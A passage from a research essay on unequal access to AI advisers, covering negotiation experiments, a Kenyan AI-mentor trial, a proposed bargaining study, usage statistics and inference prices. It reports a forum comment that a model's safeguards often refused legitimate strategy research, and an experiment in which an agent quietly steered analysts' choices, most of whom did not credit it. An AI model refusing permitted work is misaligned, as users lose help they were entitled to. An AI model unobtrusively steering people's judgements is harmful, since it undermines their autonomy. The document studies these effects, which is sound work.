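| Qwen2.5-14B | pays 1.1% more | receives 6.9% less |

These percentages are of the sale price, so a seller who receives 14% less on a product with a thin margin loses a much larger share of the profit. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items, presumably homes, dominate the results. The percentages might be quite different for cheap goods.

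The seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. The best and worst buyer models obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart against a GPT-3.5 seller, while the gap between seller models against a GPT-3.5 buyer was 14.9 points. This is somewhat reassuring for consumers, who mostly buy from companies, but less so for people selling their labour, though nobody in the experiment negotiated a wage. In Project Deal, a better model gave buyers and sellers about the same advantage, so the asymmetry may come from this experiment's set-up, in which both sides start from the retail price and only the seller knows the true cost.

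More capable models also didn't always earn more profit. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the most money as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got decent margins and closed a good share of its deals. A shopkeeper who wanted to maximise profit would have picked the wrong model by ranking them on average price.

Some of the losses came from simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's spending limit in almost 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and such breaches were most common when the user had little money. Weaker models acting as buyers also revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted offers above the list price. Developers can fix these kinds of errors without improving a model's strategy. The disadvantage of using a cheap agent might therefore shrink quickly as cheap models become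 more reliable, even if the best models improve just as much.

One effect hurt users with more money. Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest.

All nine models are now old, and later work complicates the link between ability and success. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some agents information about what the other side wanted. By the middle of a negotiation, these agents had a fairly accurate picture of the other side's priorities. But when only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved by about 0.07 on the experiment's scale and the seller's got slightly worse. The informed sellers used the information to accommodate the buyer,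 and made concessions without asking for anything in return. This happened with more than one model.

Developers train their models to be helpful, which may be part of the reason. An agent that understands its opponent perfectly but is too obliging will lose to a cruder one that refuses to give way. A company that can adapt its own agents could train this habit out of them, while ordinary customers have to use the model as sold. If so, reasoning test scores would understate the practical gap between the company and those customers.

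A weaker agent can still be much better than none. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with people in 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school, and describes the frontier models' performance as MBA-level. Few tenants or job applicants have ever had a negotiator that good. With a weaker agent, someone who would otherwise have bargained alone might get a better deal, but still a worse one than she would have got with an agent as good as the other side's. This assumes she can use an agent at all. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms block agents that act for the platforms' own customers. That is a matter for rules on dealings between agents.

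### People who instruct their agents differently

In the experiments above, researchers varied the model, while *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) examined the people giving the instructions. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and the economists compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting.

In *Agentic Interactions*, results varied at least as much between AI agents as between human negotiators, even though a shy person and a confident one can send the same agent to negotiate. The study matched each agent with many counterparties to separate the quality of its instructions from the luck of whom it met, and some people's agents did consistently better than others'. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more.

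The economists use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to get an agent to pursue what one wants. People's individual characteristics predict how much of it they have, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). Equal access to one excellent model would then still leave a gap between people who can direct it well and people who can't.

Project Deal seems to contradict this. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices or on the likelihood of a sale. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is in tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues.

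The two findings can be reconciled by how the instructions were written. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and turned their answers into instructions, which helped people who couldn't have written good ones. Participants in the other experiment wrote their own. Instructions also differ in more than how aggressive they are, and aggression is not obviously useful. In a contest that MIT Sloan describes, people designed agents for more than 180,000 negotiations. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones, though many of the designers had expected the opposite.

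If this explanation is right, a good interview at the start could remove much of the inequality in machine fluency at very little cost. The inequality that comes from the model itself would remain.

### One adviser for everyone, in Kenya

Running a business requires more strategic advice than selling a used bike. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI business advice in a trial in Kenya, published in *Management Science* in 2026 as *The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance*.

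A five-month trial involved 640 small-business owners. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI mentor running on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. In the working-paper version of the results, the mentor had no effect on average business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did about 15% better with the mentor, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

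Everyone in the AI group had the same model at the same price, so an access gap can't explain the difference. In an exploratory analysis, the difference seemed to come from which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. An AI mentor may offer several plausible ideas, such as cutting prices, advertising or adding a product, and an owner needs some judgement to see that cutting prices would ruin her. People who most need advice may be the least able to tell which parts of it apply to them. Sharp and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that people can have equal access and still benefit unequally.

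Studies of AI at work often find the reverse. Sharp and colleagues mention several in which AI made less experienced staff more productive, narrowing the gap with their colleagues. Those studies mostly concern well-defined tasks such as writing, programming and answering customers, where following the AI's suggestion is usually enough, whereas the Kenyan shopkeepers had to choose among suggestions. This suggests that AI may narrow gaps in performance on well-defined tasks and widen them on strategic ones, but one trial with one early model is weak evidence for such a general rule. A more capable adviser might ask better questions about the business and discard its own bad ideas before the owner saw them.

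The trial partly weakens the access objection, since giving everyone the best model wouldn't give everyone the same benefit. But it also makes the problem look worse, because large firms and wealthy people are likely to have both better models and staff who know which advice to ignore, and these advantages would reinforce each other.

### From prices to power

In the experiments, the side with the stronger model usually got somewhat better terms when haggling, which supports a modest version of the claim that the better adviser tends to win. None of the experiments tested political contests, where a better adviser could matter more or less. A campaign against a tax bill, for example, has dozens of participants, no agreed price and no obvious end.

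The experiments were also short. Project Deal lasted a week and the Kenyan trial five months, whereas the drift would take years. Over that time, the harm depends heavily on whether losses compound. A household that overpays by 2% on everything stays about 2% poorer, but a saver whose adviser earns 5% a year while other people's earn 7% has almost a third less than they do after twenty years. Influence might compound too, if winning one dispute over the rules makes it easier for an organisation to win the next, but no experiment has tested this.

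Nobody asked the agents or their users to notice a loss of influence, either. The nearest evidence is about the AI's own influence. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* (The Insider, October 2026, in Russian) reports another Anthropic experiment, in which 50 professional data analysts worked with an AI agent on whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. They made four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone.

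The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned their source. The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary model would probably have less effect. The analysts who worked with AI were also faster and made fewer serious errors.

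These were experts working in their own field, and most of them didn't credit the agent with influencing them. Someone who asks an AI adviser whether her institutions are drifting may be just as unaware of how the adviser frames the answer. A good adviser could use that influence to alert her to the drift, but a biased one could use it to reassure her that all is well. This applies to chief executives as much as to free users, which also counts against the view that leaders with excellent advisers would save themselves.

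### An experiment on strategic advice

Sharp and colleagues call for controlled contests between AI systems of different capability. Such a contest could test strategic advice by giving people on opposing sides advisers of different quality and letting them bargain over control as well as money.

In each pair, one person would play the head of a staff association and the other a manager at an insurance company that is automating its claims department. They would meet three times to negotiate pay, severance and which of the company's AI decisions the staff can overrule. The manager would know which deadlines are real, and the staff representative would know how many members are willing to strike. Each agreement would change what they could threaten at the next meeting, so a staff representative who traded the right to overrule the AI for a quick bonus would be weaker afterwards. Each player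 would earn real money based on the final result.

Both would consult an AI adviser in private and then decide for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that studies of autonomous negotiation leave out how much control the user keeps, and this design would hold that constant. The strong adviser would be the best model on sale with a large allowance of inference compute, and the weak one the model that free users get. The researchers would assign the pairs at random:

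| Group | Staff side's adviser | Manager's adviser | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak | weak | 150 |
| B | strong | strong | 150 |
| C | weak | strong | 150 |
| D | strong | weak | 150 |

The main outcome would be the staff side's share of all the points available at the end, including points for the decisions it can still overrule. The difference between B and C would measure what the staff side loses by having the worse adviser. Comparing A and B would show whether better advice for everyone leads to better agreements overall or just to harder bargaining.

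The number of pairs follows from a standard formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of pairs in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the staff side's share across pairs in the same group, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ is 15 percentage points and δ is 5, n is 141, so 150 pairs per group allows for a few dropouts. The experiment would need 600 pairs, or 1,200 people. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 880 pairs per group, so a null result with 150 would not rule out a small disadvantage.

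The value of σ is a guess, but a cheap pilot could estimate it. As in Project Swap, AI agents could play all the roles thousands of times before any person took part. The pilot would also show whether one role wins regardless of the advisers, in which case the researchers would have to rebalance the scenario. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds the idea of comparing agents with the solution that game theory gives for perfectly rational players. If the researchers kept one meeting simple enough to solve this way, they could measure how far each adviser fell short of ideal play, as well as which one did better.

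The same experiment could test whether staff notice a harmful clause in a contract. Before the second meeting, the manager would draft the contract and earn extra points for including a clause that looks technical but removes most of the staff's power to overrule the AI. The second outcome would be whether the staff representative objected before signing. Staff in groups A and C have the same weak adviser, and only the manager's adviser differs. If staff object less often in C, the manager's better adviser has helped to hide the clause, and noticing depends on the gap between the advisers. If staff object at similar rates in A and C but more often in B and D, where they have the better adviser, noticing depends mainly on the quality of their own adviser. With 150 pairs per group, the researchers could reliably detect a fall in the objection rate from 50% to about 34%.

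A final questionnaire would ask participants how well advised they felt. Comparing 600 people with strong advisers to 600 with weak ones would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. Project Deal estimated a difference of roughly that size but was too small a study to confirm it.

Three meetings between strangers are very different from a parliament or a decade of lobbying. But researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see how the staff side's loss in group C changes. If the loss shrinks as both advisers improve, the public could manage with second-rate advice. If it grows, having the weaker adviser, which today costs a few dollars on a used bike, could become much more expensive.

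## Measuring the gap between the best system and the one people use

In the proposed experiment, the researchers decide who gets the strong adviser. In a real dispute, someone has to find out which AI each side could use and which one it does use. These can differ a lot, because many people with access to a stronger model never switch to it.

### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with the cause of a gap, because a cheaper subscription does nothing for someone who wants a model that nobody sells. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five mechanisms that can leave outsiders with weaker AI than a developer's own staff. The post ranks them by how severe its author expects them to be, starting with the worst:

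- Non-release: the developer never offers the model to outsiders, or offers it only to a few partners such as the military.
- Release lag: staff use the model for weeks or months before outsiders can.
- Safeguards: outsiders get the model, but it refuses requests that the internal version would answer.
- Cost and rate limits: outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as staff do, or the provider caps their use.
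- Tuning methods: staff can train the model further on their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

The post is about safety researchers and auditors outside the AI companies and deliberately leaves out the general public, so its ranking may not hold for ordinary people. Cost ranks low because the author thinks philanthropists could buy those researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power. The union official negotiating with the insurance company has no such funder, so cost could easily be her main obstacle.

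When a person seeking advice about a dispute gets worse help from AI than someone else does, an investigator can look for the cause by ruling out mechanisms one at a time. If the other person is using a stronger model that she can't buy at any price, the cause is that the developer has withheld it or delayed its release. If she can buy it, the investigator puts the same fifty questions about the dispute to her account and to one with fewer safeguards, and counts the refusals. If both accounts answer, the investigator then checks whether her usage allowance runs out before the work is done. Any difference that remains with the same model, safeguards and allowance probably comes from tuning.

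While developers are withholding a model, it is hard to tell whether they will release it late or never. A post from late June guessed that models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos would reach the public within weeks, but gave roughly a 10% chance that they would be the last generation on general sale. An average release lag based only on released models is too short, because it leaves out the models that developers are still withholding.

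The effect of safeguards is easy to underestimate. The author had not seen outside researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several did so in the comments. One, who does strategy research at Forethought, wrote that Anthropic's Fable model had blocked this work "reasonably often" over about five days, even though it consisted of reviewing documents and thinking things through. Others had no trouble, and a handful of comments can't establish a refusal rate. But strategy research is close to what a campaigner would want from an AI adviser, so an investigator should count refusals on strategic questions as well as on everyday requests.

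The author expects tuning to matter least, since a model a company has tuned for its own work should also do well at most of what outsiders want. Policy work and other hard-to-check reasoning may be exceptions where AI helps less, but the author doubts that giving outsiders the staff's tuning tools would fix that. If so, AI companies' staff may be further ahead of the public in programming than in strategic advice.

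### Availability, quality and quantity

Once the cause is known, the investigator can describe what the disadvantaged side lacks. Sharp and colleagues divide this into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether someone can use an AI agent at all, which means that the provider offers it to them and they can afford and operate it. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are always-on agents that watch a user's email and calendar and flag changes the user may have missed. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 for its expensive Pro plan and some business plans, and extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Plus subscribers therefore waited two or three months, while free users may never get them, since the company has not said whether they will. Agents that raise problems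 unprompted could be especially useful for noticing the drift, since most people would never think to ask about it.

Quality covers reasoning and knowledge, speed, reliability, the use of outside tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively an agent bargains. The gap in one of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a union's AI adviser and the company's reason equally well about redundancy law, but the company's can also search payroll records and a private database of past settlements. The two would score the same on a reasoning test. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality, because tools determine whether an agent can act as well as advise.

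Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. The union official might have one agent that drafts a reply to the company's offer, while management could have two hundred that draft alternative offers overnight and look for weaknesses in each.

Each of these gaps is more serious the more people depend on their agents. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely on agents most. If the service fails the day before a deadline, these people may have no other help, while the insurance company still has its lawyers.

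One proposal for tracking gaps over time is to compare agent use across income groups and regions, and to run free and premium agents on the same tasks.

### Why a fixed lag matters more as progress speeds up

The effect of a three-month lag depends on how much models improve in three months. *Model access for third-parties* captures this with a ratio. Uplift is how many times faster work goes with a model's help than without it. If T is the current date and δ is the lag, the advantage of people with the newest model is:

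Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ)

Suppose uplift doubles every six months and the system people use is three months behind the best one. Three months is half a doubling period, so the best system gives about 1.4 times as much uplift (the square root of 2). This ratio stays constant as long as the lag is fixed and growth is exponential. It rises if growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, which could happen if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

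The post takes its numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The ratios below follow from them:

| Date | Uplift from the newest model | Uplift from a model 3 months older | Ratio | Uplift from a model 6 months older | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | about 9 | 3.3 | about 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | about 20 | 9 | about 190 |

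A three-month wait reduces outsiders' speed by less than a third in June 2028 and by about 95% in May 2029. Doubling the wait to six months in May 2029 makes the ratio of insiders' speed to outsiders' speed about nine times as large.

These are very uncertain forecasts for software research. The post puts question marks next to its June 2028 figures for older models. Its author also expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do work that AI speeds up less.

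The union's dispute shows how large the overstatement could be. Suppose half of the work consists of meetings that AI can't shorten. An 84-fold uplift on the other half makes the whole job 1.98 times as fast, and a 1,700-fold uplift makes it 2.00 times as fast, so the ratio between them falls from 20 to 1.01. This calculation covers only speed. A better adviser might also change what management says in the meetings, and bargaining experiments could measure how much. The ratio also matters more in contests like this one than for noticing the drift, because noticing it depends mainly on how good a person's own adviser is.

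### Who pays

More than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, according to figures OpenAI gave on 2 December 2026. This is about one in twelve, compared with one in eighteen in February, but the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one includes business plans (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). In July 2025, about 5% of weekly users paid for Plus or Pro, and OpenAI then projected 8.5% by 2030 (Business Standard, *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030*, 2025). The December figure is already nearly that high, but the share of people paying for their own plans may have grown much less.

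American card records give a lower figure because they include people who don't use AI. About 3% of households paid for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute data reported by Michigan Public (2026). Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which also uses spending data, puts the share at between 2.4% and 3.7% in every income group up to $150,000, and at about 5% above that. The bank found about 10% more paying households than a year earlier, while Consumer Edge found that the share had roughly doubled.

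Even in the top income group, about 95% of consumers don't buy AI with their own money. This is evidence against a simple split between rich people who pay for good advice and everyone else who uses free versions.

Employers may matter more than household income. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed over 2,000 American adults for *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. People with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, and those who paid for themselves fell in between. This may be partly because employers buy subscriptions for staff whose jobs suit AI. Still, the manager in the insurance dispute probably has a company account, while the union official may be using her own.

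### Which models people use

A subscription doesn't reveal which model answers a question. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks ChatGPT messages down by topic, region, age and plan, but not by model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares model use across products and finds that sessions in Claude Code, a programming agent, run on the most capable models far more often. Anthropic's Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work.

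Guidance makes up 11% of chat and Cowork conversations, and more than 80% of those guidance conversations are personal. If Opus handles the same share of guidance as it does of other conversations, a weaker model gives about nine in ten of these answers. Much of the strongest models' work is writing software.

Many people also don't use reasoning modes, in which a model uses more inference compute before answering. ChatGPT users once had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and on a typical day fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers did so, even though the subscribers were paying for access to better answers. In August 2025, after OpenAI made the choice automatic, its chief executive Sam Altman said the shares had risen to 7% and 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Changing a default can therefore narrow the gap in use without giving anyone a new model.

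Large differences remain among people on the same plan. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares Plus subscribers by how many tokens ChatGPT uses when reasoning for them. Someone at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as many. The employee figure compares an average with a median, which probably exaggerates the difference, but it also leaves out the programming tools that many employees use most. Even among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 14% had never used reasoning. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present light use as a problem, though someone who only wants recipes may lose nothing by using little reasoning.

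The gap between companies grew much faster in 2026. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, firms in the top 10% of AI usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user in June as firms in the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, produced 64% of all enterprise customers' output. The top 10% can be different firms each month, so the figures don't show that the same firms keep pulling ahead. Token counts also don't measure how useful the output is, since a firm whose agents rewrite its software will generate far more tokens than one that asks a good question about a merger.

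Anthropic finds a smaller difference between kinds of work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use 2.07 times as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. Almost all of this difference comes from their having 1.53 times as many exchanges and answers 1.34 times as long. Users turn on extended thinking, Anthropic's reasoning mode, only slightly more often for the best-paid tasks (34% of conversations, compared with 31%). However, Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so a clerk who asks for a marketing strategy counts as a marketing manager. If this happens often, the figures are weaker evidence of who gets the longer answers.

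### Income, sex and country

People with different incomes tend to use different companies' AI. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed Americans in March and April 2026 and found that 80% of weekly Claude users lived in households earning more than $100,000, compared with 37% of weekly Meta AI users, as The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reported. For ChatGPT, the share was 56% or 60% (the article's text and chart disagree). Roughly two in five American households earn more than $100,000. Comparing only one company's free and paid plans would miss this difference.

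Men and women also differ in which products they use. In Anthropic's survey, the share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and the survey does not represent the general population. People with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT usage, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Counting chatbot users could therefore suggest equal access while men make more use of the agents that run on stronger models.

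The best-known measure of the gap between countries is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was far behind, at 31.3% in Microsoft's first-quarter report (2026).

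Whether the gap between North and South is widening depends on how one measures it. It grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points between the first and second quarters. But the North's rate was about 1.8 times the South's in both quarters, and the South's grew slightly faster in relative terms. OpenAI likewise reports that ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest, relative to their 2023 levels, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. Fast relative growth is easier from a low starting point, so the gap could still last for many years.

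The levels of AI use are less reliable than the comparisons. Epoch AI found that half of American adults had used AI in the past week. Microsoft's figure is 31.3%, even though it counts anyone who used AI once in the quarter, as Key4biz's *L’Italia al 26° posto per l’uso dell’AI generativa secondo Microsoft* explains. Microsoft estimates use from anonymised device data, while Epoch AI surveys people. Microsoft's measure also leaves out some newer AI services, and adding them should raise China's rate in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

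User counts also don't show what people use AI for. Microsoft finds that people in developing economies use it relatively more for studying and learning skills, while people in developed ones are more likely to ask for feedback and advice. Depth of use follows a different pattern. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, those in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use the most reasoning per person, ahead of those in many richer countries. As OpenAI acknowledges, $20 a month is a larger share of income there, so subscribers are probably unusually serious users. A poor country can therefore have some citizens who get very good advice from AI while most people there have never used it.

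### What each group can use in December 2026

The table lists the best AI each of the seven groups can use, which is usually better than what a typical member uses. People in countries without access are the hardest group to measure, because OpenAI's regional data leave out countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate.

| Group | Best AI available to the group | What mainly holds the group back |
|---|---|---|
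| Staff of AI companies | Their own company's unreleased models, with tools for tuning them | Little, apart from internal limits on access and computing power |
| Governments | In the United States, new models up to 30 days before the public; elsewhere, mostly released models | Release lag in the United States; non-release and release lag elsewhere |
| Large firms | Released models and agents for their whole workforce; for a few approved partners, restricted models too | Non-release and release lag, except for approved partners |
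| Wealthy individuals | The strongest models on general sale, with many agents at once | Non-release, release lag and safeguards; rarely cost |
| Other paying subscribers | Released models and, since December, OpenAI's always-on agents on the $20 plan | Cost and rate limits, as well as everything that limits wealthy individuals |
| Free users | Chatbots with lower usage limits and fewer advanced features; no always-on agents from OpenAI | Cost and rate limits |
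| People in countries without access | Open-weight models, if they have the hardware to run them | Non-release in their country, then the cost of hardware |

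## Working out what good advice costs

Cost and usage limits are the main obstacles for free users and ordinary subscribers. An answer of a given quality gets cheaper every month, but the best answer on sale can get more expensive because customers can now pay for more inference compute on a single question.

### The same answer gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an analysis that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

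In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

The 13-fold figure is an average. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach that level, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. If the rate slows steadily and models have only just become able to do the $1,000 analysis, the analysis would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. If models had already been able to do it for two years, then a year from now it would still cost more than $200.

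*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of five- to tenfold a year, and finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. None of these benchmarks tests strategic advice. The games come closest, and prices there fell only seven- to tenfold a year, compared with 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. Prices for strategic advice could be falling even more slowly.

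### The best answer can get more expensive

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord predicted that rich and poor would stop getting the same quality of help from AI. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. While better answers came mostly from more training, it made sense to sell everyone the same model, for about a dollar a day. Ord compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. But the developer pays for inference compute again with every question, so a customer who pays more can get a better answer. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the Coca-Cola era was over, since OpenAI was introducing a tier at ten times the price.

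He offers a rule of thumb for what the extra money buys. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and:

effective orders of magnitude = those of training compute + 0.7 × those of inference compute

Ten times as much inference compute is therefore equivalent to about five times as much training compute, because 10^0.7 is about 5. From 2020 to 2024, the training compute of language models grew about fivefold a year. By this rule, someone who spent ten times as much as others on a question got an answer roughly as good as the others would have got after another year of that growth.

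Epoch's price trend gives a similar answer by another route. If one side spends k times as much as the other, and the price of a given quality falls by a factor of f each year, the side with less money waits this many years for the same answer:

lag = ln(k) / ln(f)

When prices fall 13-fold a year, spending ten times as much buys a lead of about 11 months, and spending 1,000 times as much buys about two years and eight months. If prices fall only fivefold a year, spending ten times as much buys a lead of 17 months. The formula fails once the richer side reaches the point where more compute no longer improves what existing models can do. Ord notes that many methods of using inference compute hit such a limit, though developers were quickly raising it.

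Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord that falling costs would relieve the burden, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). He and Ord can both be right. Falling prices will let a voter afford an adviser good enough to notice the drift, but if she campaigns against a ministry that always spends ten times as much, she may stay 11 months behind it however cheap her adviser becomes.

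Ord also expects that the first systems to match human experts could cost more to run than the experts do. In that case, only people who could already afford the experts would be able to afford such a system at first.

In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht focuses more on how the prices look to the public. He leaves open whether unequal access is a serious problem, since cheap models might stay close behind expensive ones. But he expects a political reaction to the impression that only the rich can use the best AI and that a tech elite plans to use it to take people's jobs and political power. He thinks groups that fear for their jobs will spread this story, much as dockworkers have fought automation. He warns AI safety advocates against adopting it for a quick win, and thinks it will make expensive state-run AI projects, which he considers a mistake, more attractive.

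Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has forecast that rising prices will shut ordinary users out of the best AI tools.

### What developers charge

Anthropic gives its free users the Sonnet and Haiku models, but not the stronger Opus or Fable. The dollar prices in the table come from AI Toolbox, and everything else comes from Anthropic's list of plans.

| Claude plan | Price per month | Strongest model | Usage allowance |
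|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited |
| Pro | $20 | Opus, or Fable for an extra charge | The baseline for the larger plans |
| Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half of the weekly allowance | Five times Pro's |
| Ultra | $200 | Fable, for up to half of the weekly allowance | Ten times Pro's per week |

Free users also don't get Anthropic's research tool or its programming agent, and only Max and Ultra subscribers get priority when the service is busy. OpenAI charges similar prices. Danjou's *The AI Free Lunch Is (Almost) Over* describes a $100 ChatGPT plan, introduced in April 2026, with five times the programming capacity of the $20 plan. OpenAI also sells a $200 plan.

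Developers and many firms pay by the token instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices that model at $8 per million input tokens (the text it reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). The previous version cost $10 and $50. A fast mode answers up to two and a half times as quickly for twice the price, which could matter to a negotiator with an hour to respond to an offer. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Inferse's *Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, at $2 and $10.

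These prices support Ord's main claim, since free users, $20 subscribers and $100 subscribers now get different models. But the highest consumer price has hardly changed. OpenAI had recently introduced its $200 plan when Leicht wrote his essay, and Anthropic's largest personal plan now costs $200.

The cost of a task can rise even when token prices don't, because newer models may use more tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) compares models' cost per task on a general benchmark in September. Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 and its predecessor $3.14, although Anthropic had cut one of its charges in between. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 for about a third of the price or less. The last few points are therefore expensive, as Ord's argument implies, but someone who can't afford them doesn't lose much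 on this kind of test.

That comparison also supports Leicht's distinction between the impression of a gap and the gap itself. A free user who looks at Anthropic's list of plans sees that she can't use the company's two strongest models. She is less likely to see a benchmark on which a much cheaper model nearly matches the best one. We can't tell from prices whether the story Leicht expected has changed anyone's politics.

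Paleka's forecast has held up less well. As he would have predicted, a $20 Claude subscription no longer includes the company's best model. But competition has pushed prices down. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes a price war in which Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares the market to model years in cars, because last year's capabilities get cheap while the newest stay expensive. Anyone with a few dollars can also buy a single answer from the strongest model on general sale, though ordinary users can't afford many such answers.

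### What one analysis costs

Suppose the union official in the insurance dispute gives an AI adviser everything she has on the case: contracts, accounts, letters and minutes. This comes to 500,000 tokens, or roughly 375,000 English words. The adviser writes 100,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that she never reads. On Fable 5.2, the cost is:

0.5 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $8

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the analysis |
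|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $16 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $8 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2 |

Management might instead run the analysis 1,000 times in parallel, exploring a different union response each time. At these prices, that would cost $8,000 on Fable 5.2 and $2,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

A competent programmer could nearly halve the larger bill. All the runs read the same documents, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread text it has recently processed and stored. After the first run, reading the documents costs 10 cents instead of $4. The output still costs $4 a run, so 1,000 runs come to about $4,100.

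The next table shows what this means for different buyers. The budgets are illustrative, though the firm's has some basis in reported costs. Landymore's *The Economics of Using AI to Churn Out Code Are Looking Worse* reports Anthropic's estimate that its programming agent costs $150–250 per developer per month, so a firm with 1,000 programmers might already spend about $200,000 a month.

| Buyer | AI budget per month | Analyses per month at $8 | Analyses per month at $2 | Time for the budget to cover 1,000 runs at $4,100 |
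|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $20 | 2 | 10 | 17 years |
| Small charity | $200 | 25 | 100 | 21 months |
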